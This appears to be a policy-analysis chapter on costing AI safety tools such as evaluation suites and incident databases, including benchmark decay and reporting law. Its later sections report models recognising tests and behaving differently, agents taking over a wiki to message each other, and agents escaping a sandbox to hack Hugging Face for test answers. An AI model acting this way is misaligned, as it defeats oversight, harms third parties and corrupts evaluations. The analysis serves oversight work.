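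Some people would take precautions without weighing the costs and benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of US federal regulations under President Obama, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, slowing AI down might prevent a disaster but also delay a cure. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lowers ordinary death rates, fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking.

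Sunstein accepts precaution in a narrower set of cases, where the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can put a probability on it, and preventing it does not cost too much. A £10 million test suite fits this description far better than a ban on advanced AI. But so do hundreds of other £10 million projects, including many against pandemics and asteroids, and the argument does not help officials choose among them.

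### Working back from the cost

An analyst can start from a tool's cost and work out how much it must reduce the risk of catastrophe to break even. This threshold is called the switching value. If an AI catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, a £10 million tool must lower its probability by one in 100,000, for instance from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. The analyst then has to judge only whether the tool could lower the probability by that much, without estimating the probability itself.

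Nobody can judge such a small change directly. The two median answers in the researchers' survey differed by 5 percentage points, which is 5,000 times as large. Officials can instead break the estimate into steps. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a lab builds a model with a catastrophic fault, a 1 per cent chance that the shared suite finds the fault when the lab's own tests do not, and a 10 per cent chance that the lab then acts in time. Multiplied together, these give one in 100,000. The first number is still a guess, but officials could test the second by planting known faults in models, and estimate the third from how labs have responded to failed tests.

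Another approach is to express the change as time. In Gan's model, a tool that gives a lab some extra safety knowledge at the start has the same effect as a head start in research. The table shows how long the head start must be to lower the probability by one in 100,000, at the rate of learning in Gan's model.

| Chance of catastrophe without the tool | Cut in hazard needed to break even | Equivalent head start in safety research |
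|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.003% | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8½ hours |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3½ days |

If safety research taught labs only a tenth as much as Gan assumes, the head starts would be ten times longer, up to about five weeks. A research manager could still judge whether a tool would save the team several weeks, but not whether it would change the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

Almost any project could also meet such a low threshold. The promoters of a hundred tools could each claim to lower the risk by one in 100,000, and together they would need to defend a total reduction of only 0.1 percentage points. A promoter can lower the threshold further by choosing a figure above £1 trillion.

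The tool might also raise the risk, for example by making a dangerous model look safe or helping its users build a more capable one. An increase of one in 100,000 would cancel the whole benefit, and an analyst who cannot detect an effect that small cannot easily tell whether the tool raises or lowers the risk. The switching value therefore works best when there is separate evidence that the tool does more good than harm, and when officials use it to compare tools aimed at the same catastrophe.

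### Whose lives count

A tool that cut everyone's risk of death by one in ten million would save about 800 lives among the world's 8 billion people, but only seven of them in the UK. The UK government counts only value to UK residents in its appraisals, so it would leave out more than 99 per cent of the benefit.

The switching value changes by just as much. If Britain would bear 1 per cent of the £1 trillion loss, its share is £10 billion, and to break even the tool has to lower the probability by one in 1,000, a hundred times the reduction needed if everyone's losses counted.

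The rule of counting only residents matters least for the worst catastrophes. An event that killed all 70 million people in Britain would cost £140 trillion at £2 million a life, even if deaths abroad were given no value. A £10 million tool would break even if it lowered the probability of that event by one in 14 million. The rule does much more to weaken the case for tools against fraud, cyberattacks and other harms spread thinly across every country.

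The Treasury requires analysts to put a set price on carbon emissions, even though lower emissions benefit the whole world and Britain would get only a small part of the gain. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) discusses a similar approach for biodiversity, with the price based on the cost of meeting a legal or international target. Something similar could work for AI safety if Britain and its partners agreed a target, such as independent tests for every advanced model. Analysts would then value a tool by how much it reduced the cost of meeting the target, and would not need to know the probability of catastrophe or where its victims lived.

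### Benefits that come late

At the Treasury's former discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £1 of benefit in year ten counted for 71p. Critics had long complained that the rate undervalued investments whose benefits take decades to arrive. In June 2025 the Treasury promised an independent review, and that December it appointed the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026).

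Freeman and Groom recommended 3 per cent, and the government has adopted it. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in the autumn Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

The old rate had three parts. Half a percentage point was for impatience, and two points were for growth, because people who will be richer gain less from an extra pound. The remaining point was for catastrophic risk, a mix of the end of society, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. Freeman and Groom cut expected consumption growth from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, but gave it more weight. They then subtracted half a point for rare economic disasters, since the prospect of a disaster makes saving more valuable. The result was 1.875 per cent, which they rounded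 to 2 per cent after comparing it with government bond returns, practice abroad and a survey. Finally, they added one point because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is already doing well.

Other projects pay off in a crisis, when people are poorer and each pound is worth more to them. Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for these "social insurance" projects, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified.

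| Discount rate | Value today of £1 in year 10 | Value today of £1 in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (old standard rate) | 71p | 36p |
| 3% (new standard rate) | 74p | 41p |
| 1.5% (proposed for social insurance) | 86p | 64p |

A tool aimed at AI catastrophes looks like social insurance, because it is worth most if a disaster would otherwise have happened. A tool that mainly saves labs the cost of duplicate tests doesn't look like insurance, because those savings are probably largest when the AI industry is booming. A test suite may do both, in which case the labs' £15 million saving would be a reason to use the standard discount rate.

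Freeman and Groom also wanted to end the separate 1.5 per cent discount rate for life and health. Analysts would instead convert health effects into money, raise their value by about 2 per cent a year as incomes grow, and discount them at the same rate as everything else. At the new standard rate, preventing a death in year ten would then count for about 91 per cent as much as preventing one today.

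For most AI tools, the choice of discount rate changes little. With all ten labs taking part, the common test format was worth £34.4 million over ten years at the old rate and would be worth £35.1 million at 3 per cent. If the £1 trillion catastrophe would come in year ten, the tool has to lower its probability by 1.41 in 100,000 at the old rate and 1.34 in 100,000 at 3 per cent. By comparison, leaving out foreigners' losses changed this threshold a hundredfold.

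Obsolescence could matter much more. Freeman and Groom want analysts to subtract it from a project's expected benefits instead of including it in the discount rate. Suppose a test suite would produce £5 million of benefits a year for ten years, starting immediately, if it never went out of date. At a 3 per cent discount rate, those benefits are worth about £44 million. If new AI models make a third of the remaining tests useless each year, the total falls to about £14 million.

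## Appraising an evaluation suite

A safety test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, so an analyst can value an evaluation suite by how much it improves decisions, such as whether to release a model. Economists call this the value of information.

Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous and that each dangerous model released does £1 billion of harm. Without the suite, developers release every model. The suite catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Each flag delays release, which costs £20 million, and the developer finds and fixes any fault during the delay.

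At each release, the suite has a 3 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model and a 12.5 per cent chance of raising a flag, right or wrong. Averaged over all releases, catches avoid £30 million of harm per release and flags cost £2.5 million, so the suite has a net value of £27.5 million per release.

| Change to the example | Value per release (£m) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| The suite catches only 30% of dangerous models | 12.8 |
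| Developers act on only half of the flags | 13.8 |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | 3.9 |
| A dangerous model that passes does twice the harm, because people trust it | 7.5 |
| Developers ignore every flag | 0 |

Developers might well ignore flags. A flagged model has a 24 per cent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it does £240 million of harm on average, twelve times the cost of the delay. But a developer that would bear less than a twelfth of that harm saves money by releasing the model. The appraisal therefore has to state who decides whether to release a flagged model and what they stand to lose.

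The £27.5 million also depends on using the release of every model as the comparison. If developers investigated every model for £20 million each, they would avoid all £50 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of £30 million, slightly more than with the suite. The suite does better if an investigation costs more than about £23 million, or if fewer than about 4.4 per cent of models are dangerous. The longlist should therefore include investigating every model.

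### How tests lose their value

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a common score. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how benchmarks wear out. They treat a score as a noisy signal of how good a model really is:

score = *q* + *ξ* + *ε* / *B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality and *ξ* is systematic bias, for instance because the model saw the questions in training. The random error *ε* affects the score less when the benchmark's validity, *B*, is high. If *B* halves, the typical random error doubles. Suppose that error grows from 4 points to 8, and one model is truly 5 points better than another. The chance that the better model gets the higher score then falls from 81 to 67 per cent.

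Validity is the weighted sum of what each item contributes:

contribution = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

The function *φ* peaks when the item's difficulty, *θ*, equals the capability of the best models, *c*. An item that every model solves, or that none solves, does not help to tell them apart. As models improve, the easy items stop contributing and the remaining signal comes from the hardest ones. The exposure *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become because it has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it.

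Replacement items have to be about as hard as the best models can manage. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing items rises faster and faster with difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. They also assume that a benchmark's producer keeps only a fraction, *α*, of the benchmark's social value, and so invests too little. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, for example, a producer that kept half of them would spend a quarter of the ideal amount, and one that kept a tenth would spend a hundredth. This underinvestment supports the case for public funding, but the amount needed is unknown because nobody has measured *α*.

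Their evidence on cost comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers and so benefits if buyers think experts are scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals. On average they earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work therefore pays better, but that does not show that the cost of a useful test item rises ever faster as models improve.

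The model also fits tests of capability better than tests of behaviour. If every current AI model refuses to help make a weapon, a refusal test no longer ranks them, but it could still detect a later model that complies. An item that is too hard today becomes more useful as AI models get closer to solving it, so a suite can last longer if it includes some of these items from the start.

### A short-lived asset

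Esposito and Zhang describe the upkeep of a benchmark with a simple equation:

next year's validity = (1 − *δ*) × this year's validity + renewal

The depreciation rate, *δ*, rises with capability and exposure. Suppose the suite in the example costs £10 million to build, developers use it to test one new model a year, and its catch rate halves each year unless half the tests are replaced. Replacing them costs £5 million in the second year. The table gives present values over ten years at a discount rate of 3 per cent, before running costs.

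| Assumption | Benefits (£m) | Building and renewal (£m) | Net value (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests never lose value | 242 | 10 | 232 |
| Tests lose value and nobody replaces them | 47 | 10 | 37 |
| Half replaced each year at a constant cost | 242 | 49 | 193 |
| Half replaced each year, at a cost that rises 20% a year | 242 | 97 | 145 |

Appraising the suite like ordinary software, with ten years of benefits and no renewal, overstates its net value sixfold if nobody pays for new tests. Without renewal, the suite is worth running for only four years, because in the fifth its false alarms cost slightly more than the losses it prevents. With rising costs, renewal requires nearly nine times the original budget. A ministry that can promise money for only two years should therefore appraise the suite as a two-year project.

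Halving every year is not an extreme assumption. The host of *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast by Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, says that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. A benchmark can also lose some of its useful life while it is being built. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode, and models could already do many of them before its release.

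Tests can stop being useful for a decision that still has to be made. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity in early 2026, describes such a case. Anthropic had used tests to rule out dangerous capabilities in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them to rule anything out. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, and they said it could not. The tests had shown that the model was more capable than its predecessors, but they had little value for judging whether its capabilities were dangerous.

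The researchers on Epoch AI's podcast are less worried about rising costs, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. In the example, if a dangerous model did £2 billion of harm, the suite would be worth £57.5 million per release, which could justify much more expensive renewal. One of the researchers, Tom Adamczewski, guesses that AI tools already let him build benchmarks twice as fast. They may not speed up checking the answers, however. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI can give false confidence when both have the same blind spots.

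### What it costs to build and run

GPQA cost about $100,000 to build, which shocked many academics at the time. A METR researcher estimates that human baselines for 50 new tasks would cost more than $1 million, if each task takes a skilled person 32 hours and two people attempt it. That is over $20,000 per task, excluding the cost of writing it. If the experts would otherwise be doing safety work, the analyst also has to count the work they give up.

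Running costs depend on the kind of test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, which take actions such as browsing the web or running code. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of these benchmarks at about $800.

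These figures mostly cover single attempts, and agents' results vary between attempts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that performance in one customer-service test fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Eight repetitions would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A public body that did this four times a year would spend about $1.3 million.

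Evaluators can make simple question-and-answer tests much cheaper by asking only the most informative questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on some safety benchmarks, and by less on others. For agent tests, the best comparable saving is two- to three-and-a-half-fold. An appraisal that applied the savings from question-and-answer tests to an agent suite would badly understate the suite's running costs.

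Sharing results could save more. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same tests on the same model. If each run cost $40,000, publishing the first set of detailed results could save the other three a total of $120,000. Some would still have good reason to repeat the tests, since an auditor, for example, should not simply trust a developer's results.

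### Open frameworks and secret questions

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. It handles work common to most tests, such as sending tasks to a model, scoring the answers and recording what happened. Other organisations also use it. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of science tasks for AI agents, uses Inspect's format and calculates costs from Inspect's logs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used the Inspect version of the AgentHarm test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built a tool that works with any Inspect-compatible test, although two of the team work at the institute.

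These examples show reuse but not additionality, because other free frameworks exist. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and that their own shared framework cut this to hours. If Inspect also saves about a week per set-up, worth perhaps £2,000, 500 set-ups would save £1 million. The analyst should exclude any set-up where another framework would have worked just as well.

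A framework also stays useful longer than the tests that run on it, because better AI models make old questions too easy but do not make logging software obsolete in the same way. Analysts should therefore appraise the two separately, assuming a longer life and ordinary maintenance for the framework, and a short life and extensive renewal for the questions.

The framework and the questions also need different licences. Anyone can copy the framework without harming it, but publishing live questions lets them leak into training data. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing how the organisation writes, checks and retires them. They also want the organisation to be independent, since developers gain from steering a benchmark towards tasks their models do well on.

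The appraisal must include the drawbacks of keeping the questions secret. Outsiders can no longer run the tests themselves, and detailed results may reveal the questions, which limits the savings from sharing. Someone, perhaps a body like the proposed clearinghouse, has to hold the questions and test each model. The part of the suite used to find dangerous models is then no longer a public good in the strict sense, although the public still benefits from its results.

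### Models that recognise tests

If dangerous models behave better when they recognise a test, the suite will miss some of them. Suppose they recognise the tests half of the time and then behave well. The catch rate in the example falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and the suite's value falls from £27.5 million to £12.8 million per release.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of both and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. But the models were asked directly, so the results don't show whether they would notice a test unprompted or act differently in one.

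There is some evidence that models notice they are being tested without being prompted to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic finding that a model's internal activity suggested it recognised a test in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations.

The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But the episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.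 In one episode, the model noted that refusing might be the correct answer to a test, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment closer to a causal test. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested, and in some cases it then misbehaved more. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests, so the resources spent on testing produced no verdict.

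An appraiser could budget for more realistic tests and for regular measurements of how easily models recognise them as tests. The appraiser could also calculate a switching value, the catch rate at which the suite breaks even. In the example this is about 4 per cent, so the suite would remain worth running even if evasion by dangerous models removed more than nine tenths of the detections. That margin would shrink quickly if people trusted the models that passed.

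### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, using scores from 26 chat models. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

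| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −67% |

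For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. A promoter could do this by crediting a suite with a rise in ETHICS scores that has no additionality, because the scores would probably have risen anyway as developers built stronger models.

A test whose scores correlate highly with capability adds little to what developers know, because they already measure capability. The test may still be accurate, since more capable models may really make fewer accidental mistakes. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores would have one too.

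Later work supports part of the finding and complicates the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same concept, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse too many harmless ones, measured something distinct. Benchmarks' scoring format was a better predictor of whether they agreed than the concept they were meant to measure.

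For agents, the link with capability is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks but were not consistently safer. Three safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer's choice of the safest model would depend on the benchmark used. On one benchmark, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models on the main measure, even though it would flag every model and so couldn't help anyone decide which to investigate.

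Funders of a suite can also pay several times for the same information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured only three underlying abilities across 134 models. Suppose a second test, as accurate as the first, is added to the suite in the example, and developers investigate a model if either test flags it. The second test adds about £10 million in value per release if the two make independent mistakes, but nothing if they flag exactly the same models.

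## Appraising an incident database

An evaluation suite catches some faults before release, but others show up only when something goes wrong. An incident database lets other developers learn from these failures. A report prevents harm only if somebody investigates the incident, works out a lesson and persuades other developers to change their systems. The benefit of the database is the harm that those changes prevent.

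Suppose a database costs £5 million and receives 200 reports. Its staff investigate 20 of them and find 10 new lessons. Developers adopt 30 per cent of the lessons, and each adopted lesson prevents one incident that would have cost £2 million, roughly the value used in British appraisals for preventing one death. The three adopted lessons are worth £6 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.2. If developers adopted 60 per cent, the benefit would be £12 million and the ratio 2.4. The database breaks even if developers adopt 25 per cent of the lessons.

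Suppose the operator gets another £1 million. It could collect twice as many reports, but its staff can investigate only 20, so they would gain little beyond a wider choice of cases. If it instead paid engineers to help developers apply the lessons, it would recover the money once adoption rose by five percentage points. If adoption reached 60 per cent, the benefit-cost ratio would be 2.0, including the extra cost. Collecting more reports makes sense mainly when investigators have time to spare, or when the existing reports come from only a few developers.

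Some fixes would happen without a shared database, because a developer that has had an incident usually has enough reason to repair its own fault. The database's benefit therefore comes mostly from fixes by other developers. There may be many of these, because *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) points out that a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar systems. Suppose four other developers share a fault, and each would eventually have had a £2 million incident because of it. If all four fix the fault after learning about it from the database, they avoid £8 million in losses.

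### The public databases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide what to publish. The Guardian has since used the project's analysis to report on deepfake fraud, and the OECD drew on its work for a common reporting framework. These examples show that people use the database, but neither shows that it has prevented an incident.

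McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but they mostly haven't. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors came from civil society. They add that public databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from an incident. For example, a journalist can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without knowing which safeguard failed.

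The OECD's AI Incident Monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for news reports of incidents and classifies them. It has the same weakness of depending on what journalists can find out. Both databases belong in the business-as-usual case, so a third built from press reports would add very little. New public money would have to buy something journalists can't get, such as developers' own accounts of causes and near misses (events that could have done harm but didn't).

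Some of that information may already pass between the labs in private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. But it is unclear how the labs use it, so an analyst can't tell how much of this sharing a public database would duplicate.

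### What California and the EU require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

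The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but rival developers are not on the list. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, but engineers could hardly use that to repair a specific fault.

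The omission matters a great deal for an appraisal. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports stay in an agency with little authority, society pays for reporting but loses most of the benefit. In the example, £5 million would fund 200 reports, but no lessons would be adopted.

In the EU, developers of models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. Since August 2026 the European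 Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules depend on somebody noticing the incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI reported the incident, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, lists it among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Nobody has shown measurable harm from the takeover, so it is also unclear which deadline would have applied.

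The AI Office has limited capacity to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A separate reporting duty will cover AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, but it will probably produce few reports for now. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027 or later, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

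### The breach of Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the open internet. The agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

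Arnold and Llerena explain why California's law arguably did not apply to the breach. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Officials also often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to come before that.

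A state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws have the same gap.

A lower threshold would probably have added little in this case, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed the incident in July and California's form would have produced only a short description. The gain would come from incidents that developers currently do not disclose.

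The later steps in the chain were also weak. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But the investigation covered only 18 days, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Other labs run similar tests, so they might have learned most from findings on those two questions.

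OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach, and Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider it reportable there in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They warn that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the EU's duties begin once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was never released.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, makes seven recommendations that together address every link in the chain.

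| Link | Problem in 2026 | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Outsiders discovered the wiki takeover | More reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer |
| Report | The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold | Mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents in training, testing and internal use; trials of legal protection for early, candid reports |
| Investigation | OpenAI limited what investigators could examine | Independent investigation of serious cases; rules on which data developers must keep |
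| Fix | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely | Plans to fix failures, checks that developers carry them out, and lessons shared across the industry |

More reports would also require better triage, which means deciding which ones to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats triage as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years, and urges the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Suppose only 40 of the 200 reports in the example contain a new lesson. Staff who picked 20 at random would find about four lessons instead of 10, and the benefit would fall from £6 million to £2.4 million, less than half the cost.

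The business-as-usual baseline may soon change. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, could also lead to federal incident reporting. If any of these leads to compulsory reports of near misses, an appraisal could no longer count collecting them as a benefit of a new database, though the database might still help to spread the lessons.

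### Aviation, railways and software

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had the space agency NASA run it so that people would trust it. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim credit it with regular feedback on hazards and information that no other source provides. That is good evidence for the early steps in the causal chain, but it isn't an estimate of how many crashes the system prevented.

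NASA also runs a confidential scheme of the same design for railway workers, but it has had less success. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. An appraiser who had assumed aviation's participation rate would have greatly overestimated the benefits, especially if the scheme needed a critical mass to be useful. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join readily either, since developers compete fiercely and are already reluctant to share technical details. One answer is to require reporting by law. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally obliged to report supply 90 per cent of the entries in the main US database for problems with drugs and medical devices.

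Software engineers use shared lists of vulnerabilities, the best known of which is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each publicly known flaw gets its own number, so the person who finds it, the company that repairs it and the customers who install the repair all know they mean the same flaw. This makes the last step, installing the repair, unusually easy to observe, because an organisation can check which of its computers still lack it. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, partly because these arrangements already exist and partly because companies have less reason to oppose them.

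AI safety faults may be harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. A patch can fix a software flaw completely, but Wei and Heim note that unsafe behaviour in an AI model is probabilistic and hard to remove from the model itself. If each adopted lesson in the example only halved the chance of the incident it was meant to prevent, the benefit would be £3 million and the ratio 0.6.

The best measurement of reduced harm comes from research on data-breach laws. Kesari (2023), whose results Wei and Heim report, found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that stopped exempting encrypted data from these laws when thieves had also taken the key.

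A £5 million scheme that prevented 10 per cent of losses would break even if losses without it were £50 million. But Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may have worked by deterring careless behaviour rather than by helping people learn from the reports. A confidential scheme without penalties, like the one in aviation, might not have the same deterrent effect. They also find that few systems succeed at both punishment and learning, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. A government that wants both may need two systems, and the appraisal would then have to include the cost of each.

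### Why prevented accidents are hard to prove

Serious accidents are rare, and their number varies from year to year by chance. Suppose an industry averages ten a year and a database prevents three of them. Without the database, there would still be seven or fewer in about 22 per cent of years, so one good year is weak evidence that the database works. Over five years, chance alone would reduce an expected 50 accidents to 35 or fewer less than 2 per cent of the time, so a drop of that size would be much stronger evidence. But by then the labs would have replaced their models several times, and the new models might be safer or more dangerous for other reasons. A database open to every developer also leaves no comparison group, unlike breach laws, which differed between American states and so allowed researchers to compare them.

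The number of reports depends on developers' willingness to report as well as on the number of incidents, so reports can rise while incidents fall. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year and developers report 200. The next year there are 800 incidents, but developers now trust the database and report half of them. Reports double to 400 while incidents fall by a fifth. An official who took the extra reports as evidence of more harm might shut down a scheme that was working.

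Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. In July 2026, KQED warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean their models had never escaped. Meta disclosed a similar breakout days later. Before that disclosure, a ranking by reported incidents would have made Meta look safer than OpenAI only because Meta had not yet reported its breakout.

An analyst can estimate the reporting rate from an independent source. If outside researchers find 40 incidents and the database already holds 24 of them, developers are probably reporting about 60 per cent. The estimate will be too high if the researchers tend to find the same conspicuous cases that developers report. In US aviation, one study estimated that the reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came from the main system, but at least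 ten others contributed.

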